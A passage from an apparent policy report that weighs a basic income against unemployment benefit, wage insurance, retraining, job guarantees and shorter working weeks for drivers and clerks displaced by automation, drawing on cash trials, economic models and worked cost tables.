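The trials also differed in how they treated existing benefits. Finland replaced one benefit with another of about the same size. The American trial added its payment to whatever people already received, and Illinois passed a law so that recipients would not lose food aid or childcare support. Texas protected only health insurance for the poor and help with energy bills. A national plan that ended food stamps and unemployment insurance, as Stern suggested, would add much less to a poor household's income than the trial did. It would also remove the penalty for earning more that means-tested benefits create, so the American results are a poor guide to its effects.

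When everyone in a place gets money, shops and restaurants sell more and need more staff, which works against any drop in employment. Jones and Marinescu used the behavior of Swedish lottery winners to estimate that the dividend alone should reduce employment by 1.7 points. They calculated that the extra spending should add back 1.0 point. Employment seems to have held up even better than the net drop of 0.7 points this implies. Their evidence for the spending effect is indirect but consistent with it, since jobs held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in industries that sell outside the state.

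Another study, by Feinberg and Kuehn, compared Alaskans with one another and found that people who received more dividend money worked less. That comparison leaves out jobs created by spending across the whole state, so both studies may be right. The spending effect would be weaker under a basic income funded by a national tax, which would mostly move spending from some Americans to others. Alaska's dividend comes from investments largely outside the state, so nearly all of it is new money for local shops.

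Some differences between pilots' results are due to chance. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots since 2017, of which 30 were randomised and reported employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across those 30, but fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

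The larger pilots deserve more weight. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. In a pilot with 151 recipients and 175 people in the comparison group, about half of them employed, chance alone can easily produce a gap in employment rates of up to 11 percentage points in either direction. Many pilots also lost touch with participants, 37 per cent of them on average, and some counted unpaid care at home as employment. Even the average for the four large pilots is uncertain, because one of them, in Los Angeles, lost 55 per cent of its sample. The OpenResearch trial reached 96 per cent of its participants near the end, so it is the best starting point for a drafter who wants a single American figure.

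### What a trial can't include

Because trials end, they can misstate how a permanent payment would affect work. A recipient who knows that the money will stop after three years has a good reason to keep a job that would be hard to get back, which makes the trial understate how much a permanent payment would reduce work. Another may see those three years as the best chance to take time off, which makes the trial overstate the reduction. Income gains can also fade. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a programme in Uganda whose recipients earned more for up to four years after a one-time grant but had lost most of that advantage after nine.

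Trials also use outside money. Donors paid for the American, German and Kenyan payments, and no participant's taxes went up. Under the 15 per cent tax in the funding sums, everyone would keep 15 cents less of each extra dollar earned, and someone with an income of $160,000 would be $12,000 poorer even after the payment. That person might work more to make up the loss, or less because each hour pays less. Trials include almost nobody like this, so they don't measure how the people who would pay for the plan would respond.

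The 107 Germans are also too few to change wages or prices in a country of more than 80 million. If a basic income led millions of people to refuse badly paid night shifts, employers would have to raise the pay for those shifts or automate them. In the Kenyan villages, where everybody received money, wages rose in farming and construction. Prices in nearby markets showed no clear change, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one.

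The trials' most serious limitation for this scenario is that they raised people's incomes, whereas displaced workers would be poorer even with the payment. A household in Texas kept any jobs it had and received an extra $1,000 a month. A truck driver who loses a wage of $59,710 a year and receives $12,000 is down by $47,710, or 80 per cent, and has more reason to look for work than before. The finding that recipients work one or two hours less therefore can't be applied to displaced drivers. It applies better to the many people who would receive the payment and still have their jobs.

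Age adds to the difference between the people in these trials and workers displaced by automation. Nobody in the American or German trial was over 40 at the start, and a 55-year-old driver has fewer working years left in which to benefit from a new qualification. The Finnish trial did include people in their fifties who had lost work, but they had lost it for many reasons, and few because a machine had taken over their whole occupation.

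### Models that include the taxes

Economists use models to study effects that trials can't measure. In *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández (2024) model an American economy in which every household receives a yearly income at the poverty line and taxes rise to pay for it. Most adults alive when the plan starts would vote for it, especially older workers without a degree, but all later generations would rather be born into an economy without it.

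The harm builds up too slowly for a three-year trial to detect. Higher taxes make education less rewarding, so young people study less and parents invest less in their children's skills. The next generation then earns less, and the government has to raise tax rates again. If lower skills reduced average income by a tenth, the $12,000 payment would need a tax of 16.7 per cent instead of 15, which would discourage study a little more.

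*Universal Basic Income: Inspecting the Mechanisms*, by Nir Jaimovich and colleagues, compares payments of different sizes and several ways of funding them. It finds that the largest effect comes from the taxes, which lead some people to leave the labour force. The payment itself also reduces the economy's capital, because people with a guaranteed income save less for bad times. If that is right, trials that make payments without raising taxes to fund them miss the largest effect.

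These results depend on what the government taxes and on whether skills still raise wages. A tax on the exceptional profits of AI companies would not make a nursing degree less worthwhile, though it may raise too little for a poverty-line payment. And if machines do most skilled work, a fall in education would harm the economy less than it would today. Daruich and Fernández also made job loss more likely in their model to represent automation. They suggest that a basic income could be useful during a transition, for people whose skills are becoming obsolete and who can't easily learn new ones, while better education prepares the next generation. A 55-year-old bookkeeping clerk fits that description well. This reasoning supports a payment that lasts a few decades, and perhaps one that doesn't go to everybody.

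### Whether people need work for purpose and standing

A job gives people a routine, colleagues and social standing. Critics say a monthly payment replaces none of these, which may be one reason many Americans prefer a guaranteed job to cash.

The objection often confuses the harm of losing a job with the effect of receiving money. Suppose a driver rates life at 7 out of 10 while working and 4 after being laid off, and a basic income raises that to 5. The payment helped, but the driver is still worse off than before the layoff. A trial among unemployed people can measure the rise from 4 to 5. Critics have in mind the fall from 7 to 5, which none of the trials described here measures.

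The Finnish results suggest that the step from 4 to 5 is real. Everyone in that trial began without a job, and those who received the payment used fewer psychiatric drugs. The reason is less clear, because two changes could each have helped. Recipients' average income rose by 9 to 11 per cent, partly because some old benefits overlapped with the new payment, and they no longer had to look for work.

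Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing whether money can replace a job. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, they offered some adults in refugee camps in Bangladesh paid work, gave others the same amount without requiring work, and compared both with a third group. Work improved well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 per cent of those who had worked were willing to continue for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill a day, so the effect is probably smaller for a clerk with friends, hobbies and a family nearby. The experiment is still good evidence that people get more from a job than pay.

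Social standing may depend less on working than on doing what others expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired, although they were jobless both before and after. Once they retired, others no longer expected them to work. A payment with no duty to work might also ease the shame of unemployment, particularly if neighbours with jobs received it too. Nobody has tested this, and a driver displaced at 35 may still feel expected to work.

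These findings are a reason to offer displaced people something to do as well as money, but a weak reason to withhold the money, since automation rather than the payment put them out of work. The objection has more force against a payment that leads people to leave jobs they would have been glad to keep. This may have happened to some recipients in Texas and Illinois, where participation fell. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, although supporters sometimes expect the free time to go into caring for children or learning. Younger recipients may have studied a little more.

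### When working less is a cost

Whether a fall in working hours is a drawback of the policy depends on who stops working and whether anyone takes their place, though economists usually treat it as one.

A clerk who earns $20 an hour keeps $15 after a 25 per cent tax. If a basic income leads the clerk to give up an hour of work, the free time must be worth at least $15 to them. The employer loses an hour of work but saves the wage, so the loss to everyone else is the $5 of tax. If an unemployed clerk takes over the hour at the same wage, the work still gets done and the government collects the same tax, while the first clerk gets the time off they wanted and the second gets the paid work they wanted.

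In the automation scenario there are more clerks than clerical jobs, so clerks who work less should be easy to replace. But a payment to everyone also reaches nurses and electricians. When a nurse works an hour less and the hospital can't fill it, patients wait longer, and the loss to other people can be much larger than the lost tax.

If labour market participation fell by 3.9 points among all 270 million American adults, about 10.5 million fewer people would be working or looking for work, close to the roughly 12 million who now work as drivers, warehouse staff and clerks. But the people who withdrew would mostly not be the ones whose jobs had been automated, and a displaced driver can't take over from a nurse without years of training. The 3.9-point drop was also measured among people on low incomes, for whom $1,000 a month is a lot of money, so the national drop would probably be smaller,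 before counting any effect of the taxes.

How much lost work matters will depend on how capable AI becomes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* distinguishes a period in which AI is a tool from one in which it can do every essential task by itself. While AI is a tool, human work remains essential and every lost hour reduces what the economy can produce, but once AI can do everything, a lost hour makes little difference. The displacement of drivers and clerks lies between the two, with too many people for some jobs and too few for others. A cautious budget for the next decade should therefore subtract about 7 cents of lost tax for every dollar paid out, plus an allowance for work that the new taxes discourage.

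## Comparing a basic income with other help for displaced workers

People who lose a job they have held for years usually earn less for a long time afterwards, even if they soon find another. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, measured this with Pennsylvania pay records from 1974 to 1986. They compared 9,568 workers who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Both groups had been with their employers since at least 1974.

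Jacobson and colleagues (1993) found that workers who left companies that were shedding staff heavily lost an average of 25 per cent of their earnings a year in the long run. Their pay began to slip before they left, and even those who joined similar companies lost a lot. The losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local job market and the worker's old industry. The study covered only people with some Pennsylvania earnings in every calendar year, so it can't show what happened to those who never worked again.

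Losing a job to technology seems to be worse than losing it for other reasons. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that Goldman Sachs economists followed more than 20,000 Americans. Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Young, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much as the rest. That finding covers only people who had a job to lose, so it doesn't apply to beginners who can't get hired.

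In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. When new jobs in their old occupation require skills they don't have, workers move to lower-paid occupations that still use their old skills.

### What drivers and clerks stand to lose

*Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?* (Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues, 2019) estimates that each worker displaced by autonomous vehicles would lose $80,000 to $120,000 over a lifetime. Displaced American workers in general lose 1.5 to 2 years' worth of their old pay.

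Retraining may not be what displaced truck drivers need most. *Assessing Alternative Occupations for Truck Drivers*, by Wang, Mack and colleagues, found that most of the jobs closest to truck driving require little extra training but pay less. Depending on the method used, there would be too few of these jobs if 35 or 50 per cent of drivers lost their work. Viscelli's higher estimate from 2018, which the study cites, puts 294,000 driving jobs at high risk, about a sixth of the total. The national supply of similar jobs should therefore be sufficient, though several states in the middle of the country could run short.

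Clerks are more exposed to AI than most office workers and less able to recover from losing a job. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) rated occupations by how well their workers could handle a job change. Of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average ratings. Another 6.1 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to adjust, and are concentrated in clerical and administrative work.

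The job market has recently become harder for displaced workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 66 per cent of people who lost a long-held job between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026, but only 57 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. About 49 per cent of displaced workers who had gone from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent two years earlier.

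### A driver of 52

Suppose a carrier lays off a 52-year-old driver who earns $57,000. After six months without work, the driver takes a job at $38,000, a third less. Large pay cuts like this are fairly common. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*, more than a quarter of workers re-employed full-time who reported their old pay were earning at least 20 per cent less.

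The driver loses $28,500 during the six months without work and $19,000 a year for the next four and a half years. The five-year total is $114,000, or two years of the old wage, which is at the top of the usual range.

Ordinary unemployment benefit lasts 26 weeks in most states and replaces roughly half the old wage, up to a cap. The driver receives $14,250 over that period if the cap allows it. Another 26 weeks of benefit would pay this driver nothing, because the new job starts before the extension would begin, but would pay a further $14,250 to a driver who was still looking for work.

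The usual objection to longer benefits is that they keep people out of work. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender tested this in Germany, where workers above certain ages could claim for longer. Each extra month of benefit kept people out of work only three or four days longer. On that evidence, a 26-week extension would delay the average claimant's return by about three weeks.

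### Wage insurance

The United States tried wage insurance within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

Under those rules, the driver would receive $9,500 a year and reach the limit after about 55 weeks. Without the limit, the payments would total $19,000. Beraja and Zorzi calculated that a supplement of close to that amount, $20,000, would help displaced workers as much as a tax on automation. In practice the driver would have got nothing, because the programme covered only losses caused by trade. It ended in 2022.

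Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50, when they were too young for wage insurance, with people who lost them just after. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the difference between the same age groups among workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed. Wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,000 more than the $68,630 earned by those just too young to qualify, not counting the insurance payments.

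Most of that gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign of lower wages, although critics had feared that the subsidy would push people into worse jobs. They also found no sign that it helped people move into growing industries, as its supporters had hoped.

The payments averaged about $5,600 per recipient, and the government got back more than it spent through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. A scheme for all displaced workers might not pay for itself. The trade programme offered up to three years of unemployment benefit to people in training, so the government could save an unusually large amount when someone went back to work early. Also, if millions of people had the subsidy, some would take jobs that other applicants would have got.

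Small rules can ruin such a scheme. Canada paid 75 per cent of the gap between old and new wages, but few people could find full-time work within the 26 weeks it allowed. Germany required people to apply before starting the new job, and most didn't. The American rule that trade must have caused the layoff was also costly to apply, because investigators had to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. They approved about 61 per cent of applications. A new scheme should cover every layoff, whatever the cause, to avoid similar disputes over whether robots were responsible.

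### Retraining

The trade programme mainly offered a training course with extended unemployment benefit. It spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. Some investigators approved more applications than others, so approval was partly a matter of luck. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used this variation to estimate the programme's effect on earnings. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but they were no longer earning more by the end of that period.

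Goldman's economists found a smaller benefit from vocational courses. Displaced workers who took one within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of worker who signs up for a course.

Age matters because older workers have fewer years to recover the cost of training. If the driver turns down the $38,000 job to train for a year, the country loses $38,000 of work, plus the cost of the course. Even without counting the cost of the course, the training has to raise the driver's pay by about $3,300 a year to make up the lost work by age 65, compared with $1,070 a year for a 28-year-old in the same position. Wang and colleagues also cite a survey in which many truckers preferred to stay in trucking even if half the jobs might disappear.

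Wage insurance may achieve as much as training for less money. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a study of workers in Virginia, found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. The case for training is stronger for younger people. In randomised trials, American courses built around one industry's needs have raised low-wage workers' pay by more than a tenth, though the organisers screened applicants first.

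### Guaranteed jobs and shorter weeks

A job guarantee offers public work to anyone who wants it. At $15 an hour, a full-time job pays $31,200 a year. The driver would leave it for the $38,000 job, so the guarantee would add little to unemployment benefit in this case. If the driver never found another job, the guarantee would be worth far more than any insurance payment.

The best trial of guaranteed work in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town that offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomised which of 62 people started first. Those with a job had higher incomes, felt better and had more social contact, but their physical health was no better. The trial was too small to show how such a scheme would affect other employers.

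Larger programmes have affected people outside them. When India improved payments in its rural job guarantee, the incomes of poor households rose by 14 per cent, mostly from private work, because employers had to pay more. Argentina's emergency work programme of 2002 reduced unemployment, but Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found that it drew in as many people who hadn't been looking for work as people who would otherwise have been unemployed. A budget based only on the number of unemployed people could therefore be half of what is needed.

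A shorter week is meant to prevent the layoff. Suppose machines take over a fifth of the work at a company with five drivers. The company can lay off one of them, or keep all five and cut the week from 40 hours to 32. If pay falls in proportion to hours, the driver earns $45,600 a year, which is $7,600 more than in the new job. If pay stays the same, each driver costs the company $11,400 a year more than 32 hours a week would cost at the old hourly rate.

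The evidence on whether a shorter working week saves jobs is mixed. France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982 while most workers kept their pay, and Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that 2 to 4 per cent of the affected workers lost their jobs as a result. In Portugal, a cut from 44 hours to 40 in 1996 seems to have saved some jobs. Recent four-day-week trials found less burnout, but the companies had volunteered and few were planning layoffs.

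Shorter working hours suit clerks better than long-haul drivers. If an AI agent does a fifth of every clerk's work, each clerk still has four days of work in a five-day week. A driverless truck does the whole highway trip, leaving no part of it for a driver, and drivers paid by the mile lose income when their hours are cut.

### A dividend, a basic income and the clerk nobody hired

A public wealth fund needs a great deal of capital to pay a meaningful income. If it paid out 3 per cent a year, it would need $400,000 per adult to give each one $12,000 a year. That is about $108 trillion in total, more than three times the country's yearly output. Alaska's fund holds over $100,000 for each resident, yet at the 2025 dividend of $1,000 a year, the driver would receive only $5,000 over five years.

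A basic income of $12,000 replaces 21 per cent of the driver's old wage during the months without work, less than half of what unemployment benefit replaces. It compares better over time because, unlike unemployment benefit, it doesn't run out. After paying a 15 per cent tax on earnings to fund it, the driver is $34,350 better off over the five years than with no basic income.

A basic income does very little, however, to insure workers against a loss of pay. With the basic income and the tax, the driver would have had $60,450 a year in the old job and has $44,300 in the new one. The layoff therefore costs the driver $16,150 a year, compared with $19,000 without the two policies. The reduction comes from the tax, because a neighbour who kept a $57,000 job receives the same $12,000 basic income.

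A 22-year-old who would once have started as a clerk on $40,000, but has found no work, can't claim unemployment benefit or wage insurance because they have not been laid off and have no previous wage. The table shows what each scheme pays over five years.

| Scheme | Driver who takes the $38,000 job | Driver who finds no job | Clerk who is never hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment benefit | $14,250 | $14,250 | $0 |
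| 26 more weeks of benefit | $0 | $14,250 | $0 |
| Wage insurance, old US rules | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Wage insurance with no cap | $19,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Benefit during a year's training | $28,500, but $38,000 less in wages | $28,500 | $0 under the trade programme |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour | $15,600, in place of unemployment benefit | $156,000 | $156,000 |
| Wealth fund dividend of $1,000 a year | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
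| Basic income of $12,000, after the 15% tax | $34,350 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The basic income is the only scheme that gives all three people a substantial sum with no conditions. A guaranteed job pays the clerk much more, if the government can find useful work that the clerk is able to do.

The schemes differ even more in cost. About 7.4 million Americans lost jobs through closures, cutbacks and abolished positions in 2023–25, or roughly 2.5 million a year. The last two rows show the full yearly cost of a universal payment divided by 2.5 million.

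| Scheme | Public cost per displaced worker | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefit | Up to $14,250 | People who quickly take worse-paid work, new applicants, most self-employed drivers |
| Wage insurance | About $5,600 under the old rules | People who find no work, new applicants |
| Retraining with benefit | About $27,000 | Older workers and those who can't afford to study |
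| Job guarantee | About $39,000 a year, if overheads add a quarter to pay | People who can't work |
| Shorter week | Little, since employers or workers bear it | People already out of work |
| $1,000 dividend for every resident | $139,000 a year | Nobody, but the sum is small |
| $12,000 basic income for every adult | $1.3 million a year, gross | No adult |

Even if the basic income's net cost were only a third of its gross cost, it would exceed $400,000 a year per displaced worker. Giving all 2.5 million displaced workers wage insurance worth $20,000 each would cost about $50 billion. This comparison is fair for a plan that presents a basic income as compensation for automation, but not for one meant to reduce poverty.

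### How the answer changes as losses spread

If few people lose their jobs and employers are hiring, targeted help is clearly better than a basic income. The United States is still in this position, with unemployment at 4 per cent and two thirds of displaced workers back in a job. Wage insurance suits older workers who can find a job at lower pay, and training suits younger ones when employers have vacancies they can't fill. Longer unemployment benefit is most useful in a recession, when jobs are temporarily scarce.

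Wage insurance pays only people who find a new job, so it fails when new jobs disappear. Its cost would then fall as fewer people found work, and a careless government could mistake the saving for a sign that workers were doing better. There are hints of trouble among people displaced from transport and material-moving jobs, the group most like the driver. By January 2026, 22 per cent of them had stopped looking for work. The figure two years earlier was 6.4 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024). The survey reaches few such workers, so part of the increase may be chance.

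In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, unemployment settles at 10 to 20 per cent if new tasks appear at a balanced rate, and heads towards half the workforce if none appear. Ten to 20 per cent of today's American labour force is 17 to 34 million people. Guaranteed jobs for all of them would cost between $660 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, well below the gross cost of the basic income, and would pay each person more than twice what the basic income would.

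Ramamurti argues that guaranteed jobs make more sense than retraining if AI leaves fewer private jobs to train for, and there is plenty of care and repair work to do. The difficulty would be organising the work. The largest American public-works programme of the 1930s employed little more than 3 million people at its peak, and nobody has shown that a government can create 20 million useful jobs within a few years. A basic income would be easier to organise because it needs only a list of adults and a way to pay them.

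Targeted help is also harder to run when most occupations are hiring less, because few of the people who lose out can prove it. A universal payment avoids millions of disputed claims. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on cash alone: job loss can harm mental and physical health for years, even in countries with strong welfare systems.

### Combining them, and moving from one to another

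Targeted and universal payments can work together. Golemon, Allhoff and Broy, in *Supply Chains, Work Alternatives, and Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest adding guaranteed community jobs, such as caring for the elderly, to a basic income. The payment would cover basic needs, and the jobs would give people a purpose and more money. Syed and colleagues would divide the returns of a public wealth fund among a dividend for every citizen, insurance against lower wages, education and public services. Even Santens, who wants a basic income for everyone, thinks displaced workers have a claim to something extra when their emails and reports trained the AI that replaced them.

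Uncapped wage insurance and a $1,000 annual dividend would together give the driver $24,000 over five years, about 70 per cent of the driver's net gain from the basic income. Insuring every displaced worker and paying the dividend to every adult would cost roughly $320 billion a year, a tenth of the basic income's gross cost. The clerk would get only $5,000 over the five years, so the plan would also need to help people who have never had a job. A million guaranteed jobs for people under 25 would add about $39 billion.

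Starting with wage insurance would also give the government better information. Every claim would record the old wage, the new wage and the time between jobs. If the share of displaced workers who find a job within six months kept falling outside recessions, insurance would reach fewer of the people in need, and legislators could expand public jobs and raise the dividend. The wealth fund has to start well before then, because it needs years to grow.

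Moving from one scheme to the next is politically hard because workers who have wage insurance may resist giving it up for a flat payment that is worth less to them. If the insurance paid the driver $9,500 a year and the basic income paid $6,300 after tax, the driver would lose $3,200 a year by switching during the first two years. A drafter can avoid this resistance by letting people who already receive insurance keep it until it ends, and by paying them the larger dividend as well.
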